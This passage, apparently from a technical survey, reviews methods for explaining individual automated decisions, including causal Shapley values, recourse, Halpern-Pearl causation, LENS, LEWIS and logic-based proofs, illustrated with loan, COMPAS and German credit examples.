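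For a discrimination claim, a conditional value like this is a reason to investigate further. Ethnicity would receive credit in any model whose inputs correlate with it, whether the lender chose those inputs to disadvantage a group or because they predict repayment. The conditional version also does not show what causes what in the world, although its supporters call it true to the data. In the loan example, it gave arrears and income equal shares even though income influences arrears and not the other way round.

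### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the interventional distribution to distinguish these directions. It also splits each feature's share into a direct effect, the change in the prediction when that feature alone changes, and an indirect effect, the change in the prediction from the resulting changes in other features. In the loan example, low income's share of 0.217 consists of a direct effect of 0.183 and an indirect effect of 0.033 through arrears (the figures are rounded).

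The comparison uses four imaginary worlds that produce the same kind of correlation between two features, only one of which the prediction model uses. In the loan example, a lender looks only at arrears, and arrears go together with low income. This could be because low income causes arrears, because arrears lower people's incomes, because something like illness causes both, or because income and arrears affect each other. Marginal values give income no credit in any of these worlds, while conditional values give it the same credit in all four. Causal values give income credit only where changing it would affect arrears, which happens when income causes arrears or the two affect each other.

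Heskes and colleagues also applied the method to bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. They picked two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, when the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. The marginal values explained both predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. The causal values also reflected the season, which distinguished a cool autumn day from a mild winter one. This seems closer to how people would explain the predictions, but the researchers assumed the causal order themselves and said that user studies were still needed to confirm the benefit.

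### Causal recourse

The direction of influence matters most when somebody is about to act on an explanation. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a person with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the bank balance and requires a total of $225,000, but this person's total is $200,000. The recommendation from an ordinary counterfactual explanation would be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

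Suppose, however, that people save 30% of their salary. That accounts for $22,500 of the balance, and the other $2,500 comes from background conditions that stay the same. With a salary of $85,000, the balance would rise to $28,000 ($25,500 plus $2,500), and the total would be exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 would therefore be enough, rather than the $25,000 given in the counterfactual explanation.

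In that case the ordinary advice works but takes more effort than necessary. It can also fail. For example, farmers might learn from a model that moving a rice paddy uphill would increase the yield, but higher ground is colder, and the lower temperature may cancel out the gain. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation guarantees the desired decision, in general, only if those features have no effect on any others. They propose searching instead for the set of actions that takes the least effort, and calculating the consequences of each action before checking the model's output.

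Their calculation requires knowing the equations exactly and assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the features. A lender might know its own formula perfectly but not know how much of a raise its customers would save.

### Letting the asker choose the comparison

Even with the right causal graph, an explanation may compare the applicant with people who do not interest her. Watson's thesis addresses this with the explanation game, in which the players work towards a satisfactory explanation over several rounds. The person asking sets upper limits on the error, complexity and irrelevance she will accept. In the loan example, "low income, therefore refusal" is simple but wrong for 15% of the applicants it covers. "Low income and arrears, therefore refusal" is never wrong but cites two facts. If she is asking about her postcode, both explanations are irrelevant, and "arrears and flagged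 postcode, therefore refusal" would serve her better.

Rational Shapley values apply a similar idea to feature attribution. The person asking chooses which other outcome to compare hers with, which features the comparison group should share with her, and how the remaining features may vary. The software calculates Shapley values for each comparison she proposes, then selects the one that leads to the action with the highest expected benefit, given her preferences and beliefs. Watson describes two loan applicants with identical records who could each get the loan through more education or more savings, at the same cost. If one wants to return to college and the other wants to save, they will find different explanations useful.

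He tested the method on the COMPAS data from Broward County. Because the COMPAS algorithm is secret, he trained a substitute model to predict its scores for violent reoffending from age, number of previous offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race and sex. Of the 264 people with the highest predicted scores, 94% were Black, compared with 60% of the whole dataset. Ordinary Shapley values attributed these scores mainly to age and previous offences, and to a lesser extent to race.

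The new comparison group was 356 people aged 33 or under with at least one previous offence but a predicted risk in the lower half. Only 48% of them were Black. With this group and the marginal distribution, the gap between Black and white defendants in the share attributed to race was significantly larger than with the full dataset (t = 3.874, p < 0.001).

This is evidence about the substitute. Race may have helped the substitute imitate COMPAS either because COMPAS uses race or because COMPAS uses other facts that correlate with race and were missing from the substitute's five inputs. Shapley values for the substitute cannot distinguish between these explanations.

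The way the method chooses between explanations is also a problem in court. Watson imagines a 21-year-old Black defendant deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. Suing is worth 5 to him if the tool is biased and −1 if it is not, and not suing is worth 0, so he should sue whenever the probability of bias is above 1/6. He starts at 1/2 and would sue anyway. Watson prefers the new explanation because it raises this probability, and with it the expected reward. But if a claimant chooses a comparison because it makes bias look more likely, the other side can easily object. His position would be stronger if he fixed the comparison before seeing the result.

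The German credit experiment best shows why the method is useful. Watson trained a model on seven features and looked at 189 applicants who scored at least 0.70 but narrowly missed the threshold of 0.74. Because the average score was also 0.70, ordinary Shapley values could explain only why these applicants had scored at or slightly above the average, but they wanted to know why the bank had refused them. Watson instead compared them with the top quarter of applicants, who scored at least 0.76 and mostly wanted small, short loans.

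He advised Ruth, one of the 189, to ask for a shorter loan. The advice suited her because she wanted to buy a house quickly and preferred changing the terms of the loan to saving more. The bank could test the advice directly by running the model again with the new length.

### When nobody knows the causal graph

World-level explanations depend on a causal graph that people can rarely draw with confidence. Heskes and colleagues require only a partial ordering, in which some groups of features come before others. Age and sex might come first, then income and savings, then credit history. People can agree on this ordering more easily than on every arrow in a graph, and parts of it are indisputable, since earning more cannot change a person's age.

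The analyst must also decide why features within a group are correlated. Setting one feature changes the others if they influence one another, but not if the correlation comes from a hidden common cause. The analyst can then estimate the effects of interventions from ordinary data, provided that no hidden cause connects one group with another.

A partial ordering may still leave out what an applicant most needs to know. In the German credit experiment, Watson placed age, gender and marital status before job, savings, loan amount and loan length. This rules out some absurd advice, but job and savings are in the same group, so the ordering does not show whether a better job would increase Ruth's savings.

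Small changes in the assumed causal order can also have large effects on some methods. One variant, the asymmetric Shapley value, considers only sequences in which causes come before their effects. Heskes and colleagues tested it on a model whose output is 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. When the output is 1, the two features normally receive 1/4 each. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength between them, the shares jump to 0 and 1/2, although neither the model nor the data has changed. Their own symmetric version does not have this problem.

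An unobserved common cause is a more serious problem. If illness both lowers people's incomes and makes them miss payments, while income itself has no effect on arrears, the figures could be the same as before, with arrears among 70% of low-income applicants and 30% of the others. But a better-paid job would no longer clear anyone's arrears, and the applicant's chance of approval after a raise would be zero instead of 70%. More records of the same kind would not help distinguish the two situations. Even someone who knows the whole graph, including the hidden causes, cannot always calculate the effect of an intervention from observed data.

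Ruling out hidden causes is not enough to establish the 70%. Suppose 70 of 100 low-income applicants have arrears, and only 30 of the 100 would have arrears if they all earned more. If those 30 are all among the original 70, a higher income would clear the debts of 40 of the 70, or about 57%. If none of them are, it would clear the debts of all 70. The population figures are therefore consistent with anything from 57% to 100%, and only further assumptions about individuals can narrow this range. Karimi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming they know the exact equations.

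Claims about the model alone avoid these problems. An expert with access to the lender's system can change any entry or combination of entries and observe the result. Hidden causes of the applicant's arrears do not matter, because the expert sets the entry directly. The expert can check a causal claim such as "Removing the arrears and postcode marks from this record would have led to a loan" without knowing anything about the applicant's life. The expert can also check the claim that tenancy has no effect on the output, though proving it means covering every possible record. Marginal Shapley values also require no causal graph, but the expert needs data on other applicants to calculate them.

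The expert must test the version of the model that made the decision, because the lender may have retrained it since. If the output is partly random, the expert must run the model more than once. The expert should also make any changes in the original record and run it through the lender's own software. For example, if the software calculates a ratio of debt to income, editing the income but leaving the old ratio would create a record that the system could never have produced.

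## Which features were necessary or sufficient for one decision

An expert with access to the lender's system can find out what the model would have done with any version of the applicant's record. The expert still needs a rule for deciding from those results whether a mark on the record was a cause of her refusal. The best-known rule is the but-for test from law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first.

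None of the three marks against the applicant passes this test, because any two are enough for a refusal. If she had only a low income and a flagged postcode, both would pass, because removing either one would have got her the loan. Additional marks against an applicant therefore make it harder for her to blame the refusal on any one of them.

### Causes that could not have changed the result alone

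*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. Neither event passes the but-for test, but it would be odd to conclude that nothing caused the fire.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a way round this in 2001. Their definition covers actual causation, meaning the causes of one particular event, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". It has three conditions:

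1. The suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of other facts, not necessarily the real one, in which changing the suspected cause would change the outcome. In that setting, restoring the suspected cause must bring the outcome back, even if we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
3. The suspected cause contains nothing superfluous.

The postcode meets all three conditions. Without her arrears, the applicant would still have a low income and a flagged postcode, and the lender would still refuse her. Removing the postcode mark as well would get her the loan. The same argument works for income and arrears, so each of the three marks is a cause of the refusal.

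This freedom to imagine other facts made the 2001 definition count too many things as causes. In one counterexample that Halpern recounts, a prisoner dies if B shoots him with a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires a second gun. A loads the first gun but B never fires it, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because the loading would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the second condition in 2005 to exclude such cases.

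Halpern's modified definition, published in 2015, is stricter. The analyst may still hold other facts fixed while changing the suspected cause, but only at their actual values. The applicant's other marks therefore stay as they were, and changing one mark never gets her the loan, but changing any two does. Each of the three pairs is therefore a cause, and a single mark is only part of a cause.

Halpern supports the change with the example of an election in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the two older definitions, each of A's 17 voters is a cause of the victory and B's two voters are not. If we add a third candidate who gets no votes, B's voters also become causes of A's victory. The modified definition avoids this. But Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, only that it is useful.

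Richard Wright's NESS test, a legal test for causation, resembles the 2001 definition. Under it, a fact is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The postcode counts as a cause because low income and a flagged postcode are together enough for a refusal, while low income alone is not. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition.

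An applicant who objects only to the postcode can therefore truthfully say that it was a cause of her refusal, or at least part of one. But if the lender dropped postcodes from its rule, she would still not get the loan, because her low income and arrears together are enough to refuse her. Her case is much stronger if the arrears were recorded against her by mistake. Once the lender corrects that entry, the postcode passes the but-for test as well, so she should raise both complaints together.

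How the lender wrote its software can also matter. Suppose the program checks income, then arrears, then postcode, and stops once it has counted two marks. It refuses the same people as before, but it never reads this applicant's postcode. Halpern discusses a similar case where two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock smashes it just before the second arrives. By his reasoning, low income and arrears each caused the refusal and the postcode did not. An expert who can only submit records and read the results cannot tell the two programs apart, so a lender that argues the postcode did not cause the refusal would have to show its code.

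### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

The definitions so far give a yes or no for one fully known case. Pearl also defined probabilities for groups of cases, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) applies them to lawsuits and medical choices. The probability of necessity, P(Y_x′ = y′ | x, y), is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both did occur. The probability of sufficiency, P(Y_x = y | x′, y′), is the probability that the outcome would have occurred with the suspected cause, given that neither did. Y_x is the value that the outcome Y would take if somebody set the suspected cause X to x, and the primes stand for absence.

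*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) also uses the terms "necessity" and "sufficiency", but for simpler quantities. It defines the probability of sufficiency as the probability of the outcome among records that have a given factor, and the probability of necessity as the probability of the factor among records with the outcome. It also proves that the precision of an Anchors rule is a probability of sufficiency.

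To calculate the precision of "low income, therefore refusal", we fix the low-income mark and draw the other two at random. The lender refuses unless both are absent. If each is present half the time and they are independent, both are absent in a quarter of cases, so the precision is 0.75. If 80% of applicants have arrears, both are absent in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases, so the precision is 0.9. The other three measures also change.

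| Measure for the low-income mark | What it measures | Arrears at 50% | Arrears at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, or sufficiency in Watson and colleagues' sense | Share refused among applicants with the mark | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Pearl's sufficiency | Share of accepted applicants without the mark who would be refused with it | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Pearl's necessity | Share of refused applicants with the mark who would be accepted without it | 0.67 | 0.56 |
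| Necessity in Watson and colleagues' sense | Share of refused applicants who have the mark | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The lender's rule and the applicant's record are the same in both columns, and only the other applicants differ. A lender could make "low income" seem like a nearly complete explanation by calculating its precision on a pool with many debtors. The precision would be only 0.5 if the lender instead drew the other two marks from the people it had accepted in the first pool. Readers therefore can't interpret a precision of 90% unless the explanation also specifies the reference distribution.

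### LENS

LENS, the method Watson and colleagues propose, looks for every short set of facts that is sufficient for a decision. The user supplies the model, a reference distribution, a list of candidate factors such as "low income" or "low income and arrears", and an order of preference among them, which usually puts shorter factors first. The user also sets a minimum probability of sufficiency.

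The software draws records from the reference distribution, runs them through the model, and calculates each factor's probability of sufficiency. It works through the factors in order of preference, keeps those that reach the minimum probability, and skips any that add conditions to one it has already kept. It then reports the share of all refusals that the kept factors together cover.

With a minimum of 0.95, LENS would reject the three single marks, which reach only 0.75, and keep the three pairs, which reach 1. Every refusal involves at least one of these pairs, so the applicant would learn the whole rule, whereas Anchors would give her one pair chosen arbitrarily. But if the lender set the minimum at 0.7, she would get the three single marks and might think that each was enough on its own.

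LENS and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition both pick out pairs by coincidence. LENS identifies marks that are enough for a refusal, while the definition identifies marks whose removal is enough for a loan. If the lender used a fourth mark and the applicant had all four, any two would still get her refused, but she would have to lose three to get the loan.

When the probabilities are estimates from a sample, LENS applies a statistical test to each factor. Watson and colleagues prove that no other method with the same type I error rate finds more of the factors that qualify. (How many queries a good estimate takes is a separate problem.)

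"Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency" compares its method, LENS, with SHAP on the German credit data and a set of spam emails. For each case, it takes the one to nine features with the largest SHAP values and calculates their probability of sufficiency, which is how often those features alone would produce the model's decision. The best LENS set of the same size had a higher probability every time. This result was almost guaranteed, because LENS selects sets by the same measure. The comparison is still a useful warning against reading the top of a SHAP list as a set of sufficient reasons.

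A second test compared LENS and Anchors on explanations of 100 German credit decisions, with a target precision of at least 0.9. Anchors missed this target in 14% of cases and LENS in none. The default setting of Anchors allows misses in 10% of cases, so its miss rate was not much higher than the setting allows.

In a third example, a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for this classification, and that replacing any one of them would reverse it. Each of the three words therefore passes the but-for test, unlike the loan applicant's marks.

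LENS can also account for causal relationships if the user supplies the equations. Watson and colleagues illustrate this with a 23-year-old man whom a model trained on the German data turned down. When they let a change in one feature affect others, the least demanding change on the list was to be 24. They set the minimum probability to zero for this example, so the list includes changes that might work but doesn't show how likely they are to work.

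LENS checks every combination of features, which is its main practical limit. A computer can easily check the 4,095 combinations of the 12 criteria in SCHUFA's new score, but could not check every combination of the roughly 250 criteria in the old one. Watson and colleagues reply that people cannot use explanations with many parts anyway, and recommend grouping features into larger units, as they did when they divided each email into ten parts. But grouping could hide the one entry that an applicant wants to dispute.

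LENS had mixed results when *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) compared it with three methods that learn if-then rules. On the German credit data, LENS had the highest average probability of sufficiency of the four (0.72) but the lowest probability of necessity (0.71). On the GMSC dataset, its probability of being both necessary and sufficient was 0.45, compared with 0.56 to 0.57 for the other three.

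### LEWIS

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) estimates how a decision would change if something in a person's life changed, so its explanations are world-level. Its system, LEWIS, needs a causal graph and past records with the model's outputs, but not the equations behind the graph.

LEWIS defines both of its scores in terms of approval, which can be confusing. For people who were approved, the necessity score is the probability that a worse value of some feature would have led to a refusal. For people who were refused, the sufficiency score is the probability that a better value would have led to approval. In the paper's example, Maeve is refused a loan, and the loan's purpose has a sufficiency score of 28%, so she would have had a 28% chance of approval if she had wanted the money for furniture. In Pearl's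 terms, 28% is the probability that her actual purpose was necessary for the refusal.

To calculate the scores, LEWIS uses the graph to find features that influence both the feature in question and the decision, and compares people who have the same values for those features. It also assumes monotonicity, meaning that improving a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. The sufficiency score is then the increase in the approval rate that the improvement would cause, divided by the current refusal rate.

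This works for the loan example in which low income causes arrears. The lender approves 15% of applicants with low incomes and 85% of the others, so the sufficiency score of a higher income is (0.85 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 82%. For low-income applicants in flagged postcodes, it is 70%. The applicant would also like the score to account for her arrears, but the formula does not allow this because income affects arrears. For people with a low income, a flagged postcode and arrears, the same data are consistent with any score from 57% to 100%, so LEWIS can give an exact score for a group she belongs to but not for her.

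Galhotra and colleagues tested their scores on 10,000 artificial records generated from known equations and found them close to the true values. When they deliberately violated the monotonicity assumption, the scores stayed within 5% of the true values as long as the probability of a violation was below 0.25. They also used LEWIS to recommend changes to 1,000 refused applicants. Each recommendation had a probability of success above 0.9 and required the least possible effort. These are good results, but the researchers had written the causal graph themselves, and a real lender would have to guess it.

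On the same artificial data, SHAP assigned values near zero to age and sex, although both influenced the output through account status and savings. Galhotra and colleagues present this as a failure of SHAP, which it is if the user wants to know about causes in the world. But the model did not use age or sex directly, and somebody contesting a decision may need to know that.

The researchers also applied LEWIS to COMPAS, using the scores COMPAS itself had produced, whereas Watson had to train a substitute model. An increase in earlier offences or juvenile offences was more likely to worsen a Black defendant's score than a white defendant's. This is more direct evidence about COMPAS than the substitute's results, but it still depends on the assumed graph and on past records, because the researchers could not run the software on edited records.

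Users without a causal graph can still run LEWIS, but it then assumes that observing a value and setting it are equivalent. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024), which applies these ideas to credit ratings, warns that this assumption is likely to be false. It is false for arrears in the version of the loan example where low income causes them.

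### Explanations in terms of concepts

Both methods assume that the features mean something to the person reading the explanation. A model that classifies photographs takes pixels as input, and learning that a particular pixel was necessary for a decision doesn't help anyone contest it. In *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, Bjøru and colleagues (2026) therefore change concepts, which are properties that people have words for. They build a causal model that connects the concepts to one another and to the input, then calculate the probability that changing a concept would be sufficient to change the output.

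Bjøru and colleagues tried this approach on models that classify celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, and they describe the result as a proof of concept. The approach makes explanations easier to understand, but it adds a causal model that may be wrong, and it assumes that no hidden factor influences more than one concept. They stress that people must interpret an explanation in the context in which the software generated it. A decision maker who sends out such an explanation would therefore also have to disclose the list of concepts and the assumed connections between them.

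### What past records can and cannot show

An applicant without access to the model may have to rely on records of past decisions. Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are hard to calculate from these records, because each one shows a person's outcome either with a feature or without it, but not both. Tian and Pearl show that such data generally give only a range for each probability, even when no hidden factor distorts the comparison.

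In the version of the loan example with independent marks, the lender refused 75% of applicants with low incomes and 25% of the others, according to the records. The probability that low income was necessary for a refusal is then at least (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75, or two thirds, and could be as high as 1. If we also assume monotonicity, it is exactly two thirds.

Courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to something more than doubled the risk of harm. Tian and Pearl explain that, without hidden common causes, a doubled risk implies a probability of necessity of at least one half, so this practice is on the cautious side. In the loan example, low income triples the risk of refusal. A court applying the same standard would conclude that the applicant's low income was probably necessary for her refusal, but it was not, because she would have been refused anyway. The standard works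 when we know only that a person had a low income and was refused, but fails once we also know her other two marks.

Combining experimental and observational data can sometimes narrow the range a great deal. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 patients died with it and 14 in 1,000 without it. These rates alone suggest that the drug was necessary for only 12.5% of deaths among those who took it. But when patients chose for themselves and half took the drug, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. The non-users' deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which is as many as would have died if nobody had taken the drug. So no user would have died without it, and it was necessary for every death among users. Tian and Pearl admit that they chose the numbers to produce this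 result.

Recent work extends these calculations. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives formulas for causes and outcomes with more than two values, so an analyst could use income bands instead of a single low-income mark. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to narrow the ranges when the analyst knows only part of the causal graph. Both help people who have only data, though the answer will often still be a range.

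An expert who can run the lender's model on edited records can check claims about the model without these formulas. If the model always returns the same output for the same input, the probability that any mark or set of marks was necessary for her refusal is either 0 or 1, and eight runs are enough to check every combination of the three. For a figure about a group, the expert can repeat this for every refused applicant and count. What would have happened if her life had been different remains uncertain, because nobody can rerun her life with the change.

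Calculating precision requires choosing a reference distribution, even with access to the model. The exception is a set of features whose values guarantee the refusal, whatever the other features are. Its precision is 1 under every distribution, and for some models one can prove this logically.

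## Explanations proved by logic

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. The lender refuses everyone who has a low income and arrears, so these two marks form an abductive explanation of the applicant's refusal. All three of her marks also guarantee the refusal, but that set is not minimal because the low income and arrears are enough.

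A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision while the rest of the record stays the same. Removing both the arrears and the postcode would get the applicant the loan, but removing only one would not, so this pair is a contrastive explanation.

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, states both conditions formally. Let F be the set of all features, v the applicant's record, x any possible record, and κ(x) the model's decision about x. A set of features S guarantees the decision if

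∀x: x_S = v_S → κ(x) = κ(v)

In words, every record that shares the applicant's values for the features in S leads to the same decision. Changing the features in S can alter the decision if

∃x: x_{F∖S} = v_{F∖S} and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

This means at least one record matches hers on everything outside S and leads to a different decision. In both cases, S counts as an explanation only if no smaller set inside it would also qualify. The definitions contain no probabilities, so nobody has to choose a reference distribution.

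### How the two kinds of explanation are related

The applicant's refusal has three abductive explanations: income and arrears, income and postcode, and arrears and postcode. Its contrastive explanations happen to be the same three pairs. Suppose the lender accepts that the arrears belong to somebody else and corrects the entry. The applicant now has two marks, and the only abductive explanation is low income together with the postcode. The contrastive explanations are low income alone and the postcode alone.

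A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of each set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2021), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, proved that the abductive explanations of any decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Their proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults in systems. Each contrastive explanation describes a way to change the decision, so guaranteeing the decision means holding fixed at least one feature from each explanation. After the correction, the applicant could get the loan by losing either the income mark or the postcode mark, so the guarantee has to include both.

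The paper's own example shows how easily people overlook an explanation. A decision tree predicts that somebody will read a text if it is short and either the thread is new or the author is known, and will skip it otherwise. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues give "short and new" as the only abductive explanation. But "short and known author" also guarantees the prediction, whether or not the thread is new. The duality reveals the omission, because changing the thread and the author together would alter the prediction, and fixing either one prevents that.

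It also follows that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. A complete list of either kind therefore shows whether the postcode played any part in a refusal, which the lender's test of changing only the postcode could not show. But the list can be very long. If a lender used 20 marks and refused anyone with ten or more, an applicant with all 20 would have 184,756 abductive explanations.

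### Finding one explanation

Finding a single explanation takes far fewer steps. The standard method is a deletion algorithm. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes it for neural networks. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's values, which trivially guarantees the decision. It then frees the features one at a time and checks whether the decision could change when each is free along with those already freed. If it could, the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it in the explanation; otherwise, the feature stays free.

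Suppose the algorithm starts with the postcode for the applicant with three marks. With low income and arrears fixed, the lender refuses her whatever the postcode is, so the postcode stays free. If the arrears were free as well, a record with only the low-income mark would get the loan, so the arrears must stay fixed. Income must stay fixed for the same reason. The result is "low income and arrears".

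One pass is enough because fixing more features never breaks a guarantee, so a feature the algorithm had to keep when many others were fixed is still needed when fewer are fixed.

The order in which the algorithm tests features affects the result, though. A lender can keep the postcode out of this applicant's explanation by having the algorithm test it first. Her explanation will always include the postcode if it is tested last. Someone who suspects a particular feature therefore has reason to ask who chose the order, or to ask for more than one explanation.

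The algorithm makes one check per feature, so a score with 250 criteria needs only 250 checks, far fewer than LENS would need. But each check covers all possible records with certain values, and there may be too many of these to run through the model, so the algorithm needs a solver.

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". It either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. To check the explanation above, an expert would give it the formula "the applicant has a low income, and she has arrears, and the lender does not refuse her". The solver would guarantee the explanation by proving that nothing satisfies this formula. If the expert left out the arrears, the solver would return a counterexample, a record with a low income and no other marks.

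Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers add arithmetic, so they can handle conditions on amounts of money as well as yes-or-no values. Neural networks usually need specialised verifiers because they have many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Many verifiers calculate a range for each part of the network instead of a single value. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* gives the example of a small network that receives the inputs 0, 1 and 1 and scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. If the last two inputs stay fixed and the first can be anything from 0 to 1, the score for class 1 lies between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges do not overlap, so the two fixed inputs guarantee class 2. If they did overlap, class 2 might still be guaranteed, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the range of scores the network can produce.

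### Models that make proof easy or hard

Proof is easiest for monotonic models, in which improving a feature never makes the decision worse. To check whether certain feature values guarantee a refusal, an expert keeps them fixed, sets every other feature to its most favourable value and runs the model once. If the result is still a refusal, the model refuses every record with the fixed values. The lender's rule is monotonic, and so are many scoring systems that add up points.

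A single decision tree is also easy to check. The expert compares the fixed values with the conditions on each branch that ends in approval. If every such branch has a condition that conflicts with those values, the refusal is certain.

Finding the shortest explanation is much harder than finding one from which nothing can be dropped. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises the known results. Finding the shortest abductive explanation is NP-hard even for one decision tree, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It is harder still for neural networks. The shortest contrastive explanation is easy to find for a tree but NP-hard for a network.

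Lenders often use ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. Yacine Izza and Joao Marques-Silva proved in 2021 that finding even one abductive explanation of a random forest, a common type of ensemble, is intractable in the worst case. Their SAT-based method still worked on forests of commonly used sizes. In 2025 Shahaf Bassan and colleagues traced the difficulty to the number of trees. An ensemble of a few trees can be explained efficiently, but explaining a large ensemble can be intractable even if every tree is tiny.

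Marques-Silva disagrees with people who conclude from such results that proof is impossible in practice. He argues that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to typical cases, and that solvers have improved enormously over two decades. He isn't neutral, since he helped to develop modern SAT solvers, but the results for random forests support his argument. The results for neural networks are less encouraging.

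### How far proof reaches for neural networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the deletion algorithm by replacing the network with a smaller one. The program merges neurons that behave alike and calculates how much error this could introduce, so anything it proves about the smaller network holds for the original. If a proof fails, the program looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If it is also a counterexample there, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise the program splits some merged neurons and tries again.

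*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tries to free many features at once. This is risky because, in the loan example, freeing any one of the applicant's three marks cannot change the refusal, but freeing two can. FAME therefore calculates how far each feature could push the result towards another class, and frees as many features as it can while their combined effect stays within a safe margin. It then recalculates the margins and repeats. A slower tool, VERIX+, can then remove any unnecessary features left in the explanation.

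Both teams explained how networks classify small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), road signs (GTSRB) or everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The features are pixels.

| Paper and network | Average time, older method → new | Pixels in explanation, older method → new |
|---|---|---|
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow*: digits, 1,400 hidden neurons | 208 s → 122 s | 409 → 204 |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow*: objects, about 4.2 million weights | 1,838 s → 1,181 s | 449 → 308 |
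| *Explaining, Fast and Slow*: road signs, about 600,000 weights | 23,504 s → 10,235 s | 502 → 231 |
| *FAME* with VERIX+: digits, 20 hidden neurons | 13.9 s → 13.7 s | 280 → 224 |
| *FAME* with VERIX+: digits, small convolutional network | 57 s → 34 s | 160 → 114 |
| *FAME* with VERIX+: road signs, 20 hidden neurons | 56 s → 9 s | 313 → 333 |
| *FAME* with VERIX+: road signs, small convolutional network | 185 s → 138 s | 338 → 322 |

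The digit images have 784 pixels and the others 1,024. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports explanation sizes from runs stopped at a time limit, so longer runs could produce shorter explanations. A complete run on the road signs still took almost three hours per image.

These are real improvements on very small networks. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their networks as medium to large, but two of the four have only 20 hidden neurons. They also tested a deeper design, a compact residual network, on CIFAR-10 images. Exact methods ran out of time or memory, while FAME's main stage finished in about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The paper gives two averages for the number of pixels FAME freed, 476 and 241, without explaining the difference. On either figure, more than half of the image remained in the explanation.

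Nobody appears to have proved an explanation of this kind for a large language model. The closest result in these papers is for a small medical text classifier, where *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports proofs that took under a second. The network received each sentence as a list of numbers, and the proofs covered small changes to those numbers, so they do not directly show which words were sufficient. The largest network in the table has about four million weights, while large language models have billions. An employer that screens job applications with a large language model could not currently offer rejected applicants a proved explanation.

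Anchors is much faster, at about half a second per digit image, but its rules come without proof. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* checked them and found that they guaranteed the classification for 25% of the digits, 17% of the road signs and 3% of the objects. Anchors is designed only to produce rules that hold with high probability, so these results don't mean that it failed, but nobody should present its rules as guarantees.

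### Guarantees that cover only small changes

The proofs for image networks are seriously limited because they hold only when the free pixels stay within a small distance of their original values. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, this distance is 0.01 for digits and road signs and 0.001 for objects, where 1 is the full range from black to white.

The size of an explanation depends heavily on the chosen distance. For the digits, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at a distance of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. An explanation may therefore be short only because its guarantee covers only a small distance.

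This may be acceptable for a camera that has to handle slight noise, but it is of little use to somebody contesting a loan decision. If a guarantee covers only incomes within 1% of the applicant's recorded income, she can't learn from it what would have happened if the lender had recorded her income correctly. The problem is worse for yes-or-no features, such as whether arrears are on the record, because no other valid record lies within a distance of 0.01 and a program could truthfully report that nothing needs to stay fixed. Anyone who receives a proved explanation should ask which changes the proof allowed. For records with a few dozen entries, the expert can often insist on a proof that covers the full range of values.

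### Explanations that are too long

An explanation that lists 200 features is hard to use, even if it is proved correct. If a lender shortened a proved explanation from nine features to four, to follow the advice in Regulation B's commentary, the explanation would lose its guarantee. A long explanation may show that the decision depends on many facts, but an applicant cannot do much with that information.

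The usual remedy is to accept a high probability instead of certainty. A set of features S is then sufficient at level δ if
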